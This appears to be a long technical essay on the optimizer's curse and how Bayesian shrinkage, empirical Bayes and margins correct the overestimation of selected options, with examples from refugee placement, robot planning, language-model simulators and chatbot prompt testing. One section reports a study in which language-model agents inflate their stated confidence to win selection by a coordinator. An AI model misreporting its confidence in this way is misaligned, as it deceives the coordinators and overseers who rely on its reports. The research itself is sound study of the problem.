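Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real proposal to place refugees where an algorithm predicts they will find work. They created 43 locations and made employment depend on the person and the place but not on the match between them. With every location full, no placement could raise the expected employment rate. Evaluations based on the models' own predictions nevertheless showed gains of around 60%. The size of this false gain varied with the type of model, and retraining on resampled data reduced it for some types but not others.

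The practice is common. In a survey of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 used model predictions to measure the improvement. Of those, 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it.

In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues tested whether the gains from their original proposal were false. They used inverse probability weighting, which needs no predictive model. This method counts only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. On the original data, the model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%, and the weighted estimate was 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4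 to 28.8). On newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, and the weighted estimate was 4.3 (interval −7.0 to 15.7).

These results give no sign that the gains are false, but the intervals are wide enough that the gains could be overestimated by several points. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided the problem because they already pull extreme predictions towards the average. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that this way of evaluating placements can report a large gain when there is none. They say it doesn't show that the real placements are ineffective.

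### More search can mean more optimism

Liu and colleagues measured how the gap between prediction and result changes during a search. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze to a place shown in an image. The planner started from random actions and adjusted them in up to 90 steps to reduce the predicted distance to the next subgoal. At 720 points along the way, they reset the simulator to the same state and executed the plans. They measured distance as a squared difference in the model's internal representation.

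The first 10 steps of search reduced the executed distance from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4. Over the whole search, the predicted distance fell by about 10 and the executed distance by about 2, so the gap between them grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

They also tested whether the same model could choose among plans it had not helped construct. At each of 300 states, it ranked eight plans from each of three sources. A random choice would be the best of the eight 12.5% of the time.

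| Source of the plans | Average gap, executed minus predicted | Model picked the best of eight | Executed distance of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the model | 17.4 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 1.9 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Generator trained on recorded actions | 1.2 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model was useful for comparing ordinary plans, but it ranked the plans its own search produced no better than chance. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but using them gave poor results because few led towards the current goal. The generator had learned to propose actions for a given goal, so its plans were realistic and relevant.

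Liu and colleagues built a planner around this finding. It generates plans, improves each with five search steps and a penalty for moving far from the original, and uses the model to choose among them. It reached the goal in 89.1% of episodes, compared with 67.6% for the longer search, and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation. In a separate test with one model, the success rate was 84.0% with no search steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

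Elsewhere, more search has helped. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), widening the search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. But in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a search ten times larger produced no successes in 60 attempts across three tasks that the planner had been failing. Extra search helps only while it is still finding better plans and the model scores them above plans that fail.

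An agent can limit the damage by executing only the first few actions, observing the result and planning again. With the smaller search, replanning raised success on a maze task from 61.8% to 89.6%, and on Push-T from 12.5% to 36.1%. But replanning also requires more search. When both approaches used the same total amount of search on Push-T, planning once succeeded in 48.6% of 144 episodes and replanning in 36.1%.

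### Longer plans

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) varied the distance to the goal on Push-T. Its basic planner succeeded in 94.0% of episodes when the goal was 25 steps away, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75.

They then added a second planner that chose intermediate targets, which made results worse. To find out why, they compared actions recorded from a robot with actions chosen by the search. The model's prediction missed the final target by a mean squared error of 0.216 for the recorded actions and 0.011 for the search's actions, so the search's plan looked about twenty times better. But its first intermediate target was off by 0.347, compared with 0.081 for the recorded actions. The search had found a plan that seemed to reach the final target but relied on intermediate targets the robot could not use.

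Keeping the search close to action sequences from the training data raised the two-level planner's success rate from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75 steps.

Failure at long range can come from the planner's objective rather than from errors in the world model. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94.0% to 26.0% as the goal moved from 25 to 100 steps away. The planner minimized the distance between the predicted state and the goal, which is a poor guide when the direct route is blocked. When it instead used a learned estimate of how long the goal would take to reach, success at 100 steps was 92.0%, compared with 20.0% for the distance objective under the same time limit. With another version of the world model, whose predictions drifted further from realistic states, success with the learned estimate was only 34.0%.

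Accurate short-term predictions do not guarantee good long plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. At the longer range, plans from the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions, possibly because sharper predictions led the planner to commit to extreme actions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites related evidence that planning quality depends strongly on errors in the variables that matter to the decision, but only weakly on total prediction error.

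### Language models as simulators

An agent can also use a language model to predict what would happen next. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. An agent with a fixed way of playing succeeded if, after ten phases, it held at least as many supply centres as it started with. The agent played once inside a language model that was given only the agent's own orders and predicted the resulting board. Ni and colleagues then replayed the same orders in the real game.

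| Simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

The same agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the real game. The replayed orders did worse partly because the agent could not adapt them to the real board. The agent didn't search for plans that the simulator overrated, so the excess success inside most of the simulators reflects an error in the simulated game itself. When Ni and colleagues also supplied the other players' orders, success inside the fine-tuned models no longer exceeded success in direct play. It was about 56% inside the simulator and 51% on replay.

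Search adds to the problem. In another test, the agent sampled several sets of orders each turn and chose the one with the best predicted result. As the number of candidates grew to 32, the predicted gain kept rising but the realized gain did not. The limiting factor was predicting the opponents' orders. When those orders were supplied, choosing among ten candidates worked almost as well as consulting the game's actual rules.

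### Agents that compete to be chosen

In some systems, several agents each propose an answer or plan and state how confident they are in it, and a coordinator picks the proposal with the highest confidence score. The errors in these scores can then depend on the selection rule.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether payoffs change the confidence that language-model agents state. Six agents answered each of 200 web-search queries, and a coordinator would select two of the six. The researchers froze each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to state its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents benefited from being selected, their stated confidence was on average 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when nothing depended on the reply (95% interval 0.196 to 0.249). Among agents whose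 original confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% now stated a confidence above the cutoff.

Noise can't explain this increase. The answers and evidence were the same in both conditions, and the neutral condition accounts for variation from asking again. The shift was in the rewarded direction, and it shrank to 0.070 when Zhou and colleagues added a reward for accurate confidence. Even then, 51.6% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff.

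The reward for accuracy was a Brier score, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is relevant, 0 if not). An agent that believes its chance is q but states q + d loses d² on average. Being selected brings a fixed benefit, so if w is the weight on the accuracy score, exaggerating enough to cross the cutoff pays whenever

benefit of selection > w × d²

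Suppose an agent believes its chance is 0.60 and needs to state 0.66 to be selected. With w = 1, the penalty for this exaggeration is 0.0036. If selection is worth 0.1, the agent gains from any exaggeration of up to about 0.32 that secures a place. However large w is, an agent close enough to the cutoff still gains by exaggerating.

Averaging the agents' replies over repeated questions would therefore preserve the inflation. A correction fitted to the confidence they stated when nothing was at stake would be too small. However, the agents knew the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would exaggerate if they weren't told the payoffs explicitly.

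One solution is to cancel the benefit of selection, so that agents gain only from accuracy. Zhou and colleagues gave agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible reply. With the accuracy reward alone, stated confidence differed from the agent's original belief by 0.325 on average. Cancelling the benefit as well reduced the difference to 0.007. But the coordinator has to know what selection is worth to each agent. In simulations where a program chose the most profitable reply, a 5% error in that value left the coordinator making the same selection as it would from honest replies on only about 15% of queries. A more elaborate rule, which also charged agents for displacing others, produced the same selection on 46.5%.

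## Bayesian shrinkage: pulling each estimate towards the average

Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average value of similar options, and moves noisy estimates further than precise ones. Smith and Winkler proposed it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse and called it "disciplined skepticism". To use it, an agent needs some idea of how widely true values vary and how large the scoring errors are.

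The first section stated the posterior mean for normally distributed true values and errors. To derive it, let v be an option's true value and s its score, with μ, τ and σ as before (the prior mean, the prior standard deviation and the standard deviation of the errors). By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v, once the agent has seen s, is proportional to the prior density of v times the density of s given v. The logarithm of that product is, up to a constant,

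−(v − μ)² / (2τ²) − (s − v)² / (2σ²)

This is a quadratic in v, so v still has a normal distribution after the agent sees the score. The mean of that distribution is where the expression peaks, which is where (v − μ)/τ² equals (s − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

posterior mean = (μ/τ² + s/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = μ + reliability × (s − μ)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the score, each weighted by one over its variance. The posterior variance is reliability × σ². In the running example, shrinkage halves each score, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71.

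### Why the winner needs no extra correction

The winner needs no extra correction for having been picked, beyond the shrinkage to its posterior mean that every option gets. The first section explained this for independent options and errors, but it holds more generally. For any given set of scores, the agent's pick is fixed and its expected true value equals its posterior mean. Because this is true for every set of scores, it is also true on average over all of them, whatever rule the agent uses to pick.

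Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove the same result for experiments that a company launches only if the measured effect passes a threshold. If we consider only launched experiments, the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are both divided by the chance of passing, so the posterior doesn't change. They also simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant gains. The raw estimates for these were too high, while the shrunken ones were right on average.

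The proof that top scores are too high does not apply to shrunken estimates, although a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that these are just new estimates and must suffer from the same problem. The proof assumes that the best option's score averages to its true value, but shrunken estimates do not average to the true value. In the running example, an option truly worth 2 gets an average score of 2 and an average shrunken estimate of only 1. Shrinkage gives up accuracy for options with a given true value to gain accuracy for options with a given score, which is what the agent can see.

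The result depends on three premises.

- The prior matches the options that the agent actually meets, and the assumed errors match the actual errors.
- Each posterior mean uses all the evidence that went into the selection.
- The agent reports on an option using all its measurements, and doesn't pick the most flattering one.

The second premise failed in another of Mudd and colleagues' simulations. Launches had to do well on two correlated measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the revenue forecast used only the revenue data. Shrinkage then went too far, because a good result on clicks was further evidence of a good effect on revenue.

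Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, gives an example that violates the third. Someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. If each group average has noise of 1 and the treatment comes from a standard normal prior, the reported figure is too high by 1.54 on average, and halving it still leaves an average error of 0.77. If each group had instead measured a different treatment drawn from that prior, the halved top score would be right on average.

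### Dawid's paradox

Classical statistics requires an adjustment when the data suggested which quantity to estimate. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesian statistics requires no such adjustment, even when the two approaches otherwise give nearly the same answer. He found nothing illogical in this, but he thought the convenient priors behind it assume too much.

The conflict is sharpest with a very wide prior, which people often use to express ignorance. The reliability is then close to 1, so the winner's posterior mean is almost the same as its raw score. That would be correct if true values really were so widely spread, since the highest score would then nearly always belong to the best option. It is wrong if the prior is wide only because the agent doesn't know much.

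*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) demonstrates the effect with simulated drugs. True effects had a variance of 1 and the noise had a variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. Senn drew ten drugs at a time and plotted true effect against measured effect, first for 500 drugs picked at random and then for 500 picked because they had the highest measured effect of their ten. The slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. The selected drugs had higher measured effects, but a given measured effect predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

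His explanation is that a fully specified prior contains a great deal of information. To learn from data that true effects follow a particular normal curve, someone would need almost perfect measurements of thousands of them. Compared with that, nine more noisy scores add nothing. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, describes priors that express little knowledge about one effect as "infinitely informative about themselves".

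A more realistic prior treats the average as uncertain. Senn supposes that the drugs belong to one chemical class, whose average effect is unknown. The other drugs' scores then affect the estimate for the top drug, because they are evidence about the class average. In his numerical example, the noise variance is ½, the top drug scores 3 and the others average 1. The simple prior shrinks the 3 to 2. With ten drugs, his formula gives 1.73 if three quarters of the variance in true effects lies between classes, and 2.12 if only one quarter does.

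The other scores can raise or lower the estimate for the drug that scored 3. An average of 1 suggests the class is better than expected, which raises the estimate. But if drugs in a class are much alike, a score far above the others is more likely to be luck, which lowers the estimate. Even in this model, the same set of scores would give that drug the same estimate if someone had picked it in advance rather than for having the highest score.

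### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all scores are equally noisy and all options have the same prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice and has the same regret. Shrinkage does change the forecast of the chosen option's value, which affects any decision that compares that option with something outside the ranking, such as the current system.

With unequal noise, shrinkage can also change which option wins. Take a standard normal prior and two options.

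| Option | Score | Standard deviation of noise | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |

Option A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. A would need a score above 8 to be the better choice. A still has a 16% chance of being worth more than B, because both posterior means are uncertain estimates.

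Over many such pairs, always choosing the action with the higher score would give an average true value of 0.32, while choosing the one with the higher posterior mean would give 0.40. An agent that knew the true values would average 0.56. So shrinkage reduces regret here as well as overestimation, as it would have for the person choosing between labelled boxes of coins in the first section.

However, shrinkage favours noisy options when their estimates are below the average, so it is not simply a penalty for uncertainty. If A had scored −1 and B −0.5, their posterior means would be −0.2 and −0.4, and A would move ahead of B. Rankings can also change when the noise is equal but the options come from populations with different averages, since each estimate moves towards the average of its own population.

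### Estimating the prior from the scores themselves

An agent that compares many options can estimate the prior from their scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. The average score estimates μ. The variance of the scores estimates τ² + σ², so an agent that knows the noise variance σ² can subtract it to estimate τ².

The best-known version goes back to Willard James and Charles Stein in 1961. With N equally noisy scores, it moves each one towards their average and keeps this fraction of its distance:

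1 − (N − 3) σ² / (sum of squared distances of the scores from their average)

With four or more options, the total squared error of these estimates is lower on average than that of the raw scores, whatever the true values are. Individual options, such as a truly exceptional one, may still get a worse estimate.

In the running example with 16 options, the fraction averages exactly 0.5, the correct reliability, but its standard deviation across batches is about 0.2. A lucky top score also makes the batch look more spread out, so the formula shrinks too little when the winner's error is large. As a result, about 0.1 of the original overestimation of 1.25 remains. With four options, about 0.4 of the original 0.73 remains. Estimating the prior works much better for an agent that scores hundreds of options, or that keeps records of past scores, than for one choosing among four.

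Tweedie's formula does without an explicit prior. If f(s) is the density of scores across all options, and the errors are normal,

posterior mean = s + σ² × (slope of log f at s)

To derive the formula, we write f(s) as the average, over all possible true values v, of the normal density of an error of s − v. Differentiating that density with respect to s multiplies it by (v − s)/σ². The slope of f at s is therefore f(s) times the average of (v − s)/σ² among options with score s, and solving for the average of v gives the formula.

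High scores usually lie where the density is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula corrects them downward. In the running example, the slope at 2.50 is −2.50/2, or −1.25, which gives the posterior mean of 1.25 again. The formula works for any distribution of true values, but the slope is hard to estimate at the winner's score because few scores lie that far out in the tail.

### A chatbot's gains before and after shrinkage

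In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied empirical Bayes to a series of prompt changes. SAGE is a system in which language-model agents study a program's failures and rewrite its instructions. They ran it for eight cycles on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, they tested up to three new prompts against the current one on real users for about 48 hours. They adopted the prompt with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, if the gain was positive and the prompt passed safety checks.

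Seven of the eight cycles produced a winner, and their measured gains compound to a total improvement of 29.4%. To correct this total, Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal prior to all 19 prompts tested, including the losers. The prior had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the noise in a single test averaged 3.05%. Shrinkage reduced the total to 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). The table shows four of the winners, ordered by measured gain.

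| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | Reliability | Gain after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16% | 0.43 | 1.91% |

Shrinkage changes the order of the gains because the noise differed between tests. Cycle 1 had the second-largest measured gain but has the smallest of these four after shrinkage, and cycle 5 moves just ahead of cycle 8. Zhu and colleagues used shrinkage only to report the gains, and chose which prompts to adopt by their raw scores.

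As a check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection under the fitted prior and subtracted the expected bias from each winner, which gave 11.1%. Next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app and its users were also changing, and the team doesn't count this as confirmation.

Much of the corrected total comes from the prior mean, an average gain of 1.02%. This mean is estimated from nineteen noisy tests with a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the true average could easily be zero. Shrinking the same seven winners towards zero instead of 1.02% gives a total of about 8%. The published interval leaves out the uncertainty in the prior mean because it treats the fitted prior as exact.

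The prior mean also affects whether an agent should act. If an untested rewrite helps by 1.02% on average, a prompt with a measured loss of 1% and a reliability of 0.3 has an expected gain of 0.4%. A rule of adopting only prompts with measured gains is then too strict. In Hu and Tang's loops, most rewrites did harm, so the prior mean would be negative and the same rule would be too lax.

### Fat tails and Meta's experiments

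A normal prior implies that very large true values almost never occur. If a few options are far better than the rest, shrinking every score by the same fraction discards part of the gain from those options. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) found this pattern in the effects of changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing.

Suppose the true values of 90% of options have a standard deviation of ⅓, and those of the other 10% have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is still 1, and the noise is still normal with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that looked only at variances would calculate a reliability of one half and halve every score. The table compares the halved scores with the correct posterior mean and with the rule that Mudd and colleagues use at Meta.

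| Score | Halved | Correct posterior mean | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.46 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.50 | 4.33 |

Halving the score overestimates an option that scores 2, which is probably an ordinary option with a lucky error, and greatly underestimates one that scores 5, which is almost certainly exceptional.

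Meta's rule, called Bayesian hybrid shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance. With a prior mean of zero and an overall variance τ² estimated from past experiments, the variance for an experiment with score s is (s² + τ²)/4. A larger score thus widens its own prior and shrinks by a smaller fraction. The amount subtracted from a positive score is

4σ²s / (s² + τ² + 4σ²)

which falls towards zero as the score grows. Under ordinary shrinkage the amount keeps growing in proportion to the score.

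Mudd and colleagues tested the hybrid rule on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, each time on different users. They used the first run to predict the second. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid rule, 21% below the raw figure. Ordinary shrinkage pulled the winners too far towards zero. In a shorter paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) add that the 90% intervals from all three methods contained the second result 91% or 92% of the time.

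The second run is also noisy, and no method can predict that noise, so the relative improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger than measured. But these averages cover all 167 experiments, with no separate figure for the winners.

The hybrid rule shrinks high scores too little when true values are normally distributed. With both standard deviations at 1, it never subtracts more than 0.89. The top score among 1,000 options averages 4.58 and the option behind it is worth 2.29 on average, but the rule reduces 4.58 only to about 3.9. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, too, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct. When true values had very fat tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage, while the hybrid rule did better than the raw estimates at every tail thickness they tried.

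Trusting extreme scores makes sense only if the errors have thinner tails than the true values. This is plausible when each score is an average over many users. But when a reward model occasionally overrates a bad answer, the errors have heavier tails than the true values, and the highest scores may need the most shrinkage.

### A prior that is too wide, and an error that all options share

Suppose the agent assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 3 when it is actually 1. It then calculates a reliability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. With 16 options, it shrinks the average top score only from 2.50 to 2.25, so 1.00 of the 1.25 overestimation remains. If it instead assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, it calculates a reliability of 0.2 and shrinks the average top score to 0.50, which is 0.75 too low.

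*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that people's priors are usually wider than the real spread of true values, because people widen a prior to express ignorance. Shrinkage then removes only part of the bias.

The width of the prior affects only the forecast when all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can also restore the wrong choice when the noise differs between options. If the prior's assumed standard deviation is 3, option A from the earlier example shrinks from 3 to 2.08 and option B from 2 to 1.95, so the agent chooses A again. This happens whenever the assumed standard deviation is above about 2.7.

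These mistakes matter most at the top of the ranking. For an option picked at random, using a shrinkage factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 causes no error on average, because the option's score is as likely to be below the mean as above it. For the best of 1,000 options, the same mistake raises the forecast from 2.29 to 4.12. Dawid made this point in a remark published under Senn's 2013 post, writing that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when the data determine which quantity to estimate, especially through some kind of optimization.

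An agent can often detect that its prior has the wrong width. If true values had a standard deviation of 3 and errors had one of 1, scores would have a standard deviation of 3.16, and a sample of 16 scores with a standard deviation near 1.41 would be very unlikely. A mistake about the noise is harder to detect. If scores have a variance of 2, true values could account for half of it, giving a reliability of 0.5, or for three quarters, giving 0.75. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs repeated measurements, and even those don't help if the scorer makes the same mistake every time, as a world model does when it evaluates the same plan twice.

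Shrinkage also doesn't reliably remove an error that affects every option alike. If all 16 scores are too high by 1, shrinking them by half towards a known mean of zero leaves the estimates 0.5 too high. Shrinking them towards their own average leaves them 1 too high, because the average contains the same error. The error doesn't change the ranking, but it distorts a comparison with the current system. This weakness left errors of up to 8.5 points in Hu and Tang's shrunken estimates.

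### Choices with no track record

Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) that people often can't use the Bayesian remedy where they need it most. A well-founded prior requires a record of past estimates paired with carefully measured results, and few charities have such a record.

His example is treatment for parasitic worms. The case for its large long-term benefits rests on follow-ups to a single study, in a place where infections were much heavier than in most of today's programmes. An analyst has to estimate how far that result carries over, with little evidence to go on. For technologies such as whole-brain emulation, he wavered between a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, then settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

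He rejects two ways of filling the gap. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely. He objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." The method works for someone who knows that a friend is one block away but not in which direction, but it works badly for someone guessing the effect of tripling a vitamin dose, who would do better to consult an expert.

The other way to choose a prior is to use intuition, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed. Christian Smith thinks intuition deserves weight, but that calling the result a Bayesian adjustment makes ordinary judgement look like a method. He prefers options that look good under several models, and programmes whose results people can measure soon.

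In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), one critic argued that shrinkage doesn't change the ranking unless some options are better understood than others, so it has little bearing on a choice among equally obscure ones. Christian Smith replied that obscure projects are not equally obscure, and that nobody knows how well supported each one's estimate is. If so, the noise differs between options by unknown amounts, which means shrinkage could change the choice but the agent can't calculate how much to shrink each estimate.

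The same critic held that everyone has a prior, whether they state it or not, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. Another commenter replied that this gives no guidance when several priors seem equally reasonable but favour different actions. Placing a prior over those priors only raises the same problem of which prior to choose. The critic answered that one should average over the priors and choose the action with the highest expected result.

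The second commenter also noted that Smith and Winkler's guarantee holds under whatever prior the agent adopts, so it doesn't show that the prior fits the world. Suppose someone assumes that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then flips each of 1,000 fair coins ten times. At least one coin will almost certainly show nine or ten heads, giving it a posterior mean of 0.83 or 0.92. The person would wrongly prefer that coin, which lands heads 50% of the time, to one known to land heads 60% of the time.

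The obvious response is that nobody should hold such a prior about coins. The prior would also be visibly wrong from the data, because the 1,000 results would vary no more than expected by chance, and empirical Bayes would shrink them all to about one half. An agent that scores thousands of answers or prompts of the same kind can make this correction, but someone making a single choice among a few dissimilar projects can't, so Christian Smith's objection stands in that case. GiveWell accepts the point about its own work, saying in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct, because it seldom observes the true values.

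His alternatives are less specific to the problem than they seem. As the critic pointed out, using several models and gathering more information would help equally with an option picked at random. Both reduce the overestimation by making the estimates more reliable. But choosing the option that the most models favour is still choosing a maximum, so the number of models favouring it will tend to be too high as well.

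### Estimates that are already shrunk

A reader of Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* was puzzled at first because the effect seemed to contradict a basic rule of probability, that an agent's present expectation must equal the average of its later expectations. An agent that knows it will be disappointed on average should already have lowered its estimate. The reader concluded that the scores in these examples are measurements, such as sample averages, rather than expectations, and that a measurement can be predictably too high once someone has selected it.

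So a coherent Bayesian agent, whose estimates are all posterior means given everything it knows, should not shrink them again. In the running example, a second shrinkage would turn a correct forecast of 1.25 into 0.63 and could make the agent reject options worth taking.

How much an agent's estimate needs shrinking therefore depends on how it was produced. The share of 16 test items answered correctly with a given prompt is a raw measurement and needs shrinking. A prediction from a model trained to minimize squared error is already closer to an expectation, at least for cases like its training data. Bansak and colleagues suggested that shrinkage from this kind of training may have protected their forecasts for refugees.

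Shrinkage can also be incomplete. In a comment thread on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader asked whether the whole problem came from treating unbiased estimates as posterior means. Another replied that an agent could compute a separate Bayesian estimate for each option and still overestimate the winner if it ignored information the options share. This happens in Senn's model when the class average is unknown, because each drug's estimate is incomplete until it accounts for the other drugs' scores.

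A coherent agent doesn't expect to be disappointed, but it can still be disappointed every time, as the person with the 1,000 coins is.

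## Margins: subtracting a safety allowance

A margin is an amount that an agent subtracts from an option's estimate, or by which it requires the estimate to exceed the default, before acting on it. A fixed margin is the same for every option, so it can't change which one ranks first and matters only when the agent compares the top option with the default. A scaled margin is larger for options with noisier estimates, so it can change the ranking. The usual version ranks options by their lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus k times the standard deviation of that option's noise.

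The two options from the previous section show the difference. Option A scored 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and option B scored 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | A |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.6 | 1.6 | B |

The last two rules agree here, but they differ when scores are low. If A had scored −1 and B −0.5, B would have the higher lower bound (−1 versus −3), but A would have the higher posterior mean. More noise reduces an option's lower bound whatever its score.

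Whether that helps depends on how many noisy options the agent has. The next table shows the average true value of the agent's choice when true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Options | Highest score | Lower bound, k = 1 | Lower bound, k = 2 | Highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy (2), one precise (0.5) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Eight of each | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.31 |

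With eight noisy options, the highest score usually belongs to one with a large error, and the penalty keeps the agent from choosing it. With only one noisy option, the penalty mostly makes the agent ignore useful evidence. At k = 2, the agent takes the noisy option only if it scores 3 points more than the precise one. The lower bound has an advantage over the posterior mean because it requires no prior, only the size of the noise.

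### How large a margin the top option needs

Suppose the default is worth zero and the options are worse than that on average, with a prior mean μ below zero. True values have standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ. An agent that wants the highest expected value should accept the top option if its posterior mean is positive:

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − μ) > 0

Solving for the score gives the threshold that Hu and Tang state for a single round of a self-improvement loop:

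score > −μ σ² / τ²

If μ = −2, τ = 2 and σ = 4, the margin is 2 × 16 / 4 = 8. The reliability is 0.2, so an option that scores 8 has a posterior mean of −2 + 0.2 × 10 = 0, which equals the value of the default.

The formula doesn't include N because the winner's posterior mean needs no extra correction for selection. But having more options makes it more likely that one of them passes.

| Options | Average top score | Chance that the top score exceeds 8 | Average gain, accepting any positive score | Average gain, margin of 8 |
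|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 5% | −0.68 | +0.02 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 18% | −0.42 | +0.06 |
| 256 | 10.6 | 96% | +0.53 | +0.53 |

Without a margin, the agent loses on average with 4 or 16 options. With 256 options, the best one is usually good enough that the margin hardly matters unless it is too wide. Raising the margin from 8 to 12 with 256 options cuts the average gain from 0.53 to 0.21, and raising it to 16 cuts the gain to 0.01.

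A margin of zero is right only if the options are worth the same as the default on average. If they are better on average, the right margin is negative. For the mental-health chatbot in the previous section, the fitted prior and the average noise give a margin of about −2.7%, so the rule would adopt some prompts that measured worse than the current one. That number depends heavily on the prior mean, which is uncertain.

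A significance test also sets a margin, but bases it only on the noise. At the usual one-sided 5% level the margin is 1.64σ, or 6.6 in the example. Changing τ to 1 raises the Bayes margin to 32, and changing μ to −0.5 instead lowers it to 2, but the test's margin stays at 6.6 in both cases.

The simple threshold requires independent errors. If the options share part of their error, as rewrites compared with the same incumbent do, an option's posterior mean also depends on the other options' scores. Suppose there are four options and half of the noise variance in the example is shared. Hu and Tang's general formula gives an option that scores 8 a posterior mean of +1.33 if the four scores average −2, but −0.12 if they average 4. A high average suggests the incumbent was unlucky on these items, which makes every rewrite look better than it is. Hu and Tang also note that the rule is optimal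 only for a single decision, since it ignores how accepting a change affects later rounds.

### Deciding and forecasting need different margins

If an agent instead wants a margin that corrects its forecast of the chosen option's true value, that margin does depend on N. In the running example, where both standard deviations are 1, the average overestimation is 0.73 for 4 options, 1.25 for 16 and 2.0 for 256. If the agent always subtracted 1.25, its forecasts would be 0.52 too low on average with 4 options and 0.75 too high with 256.

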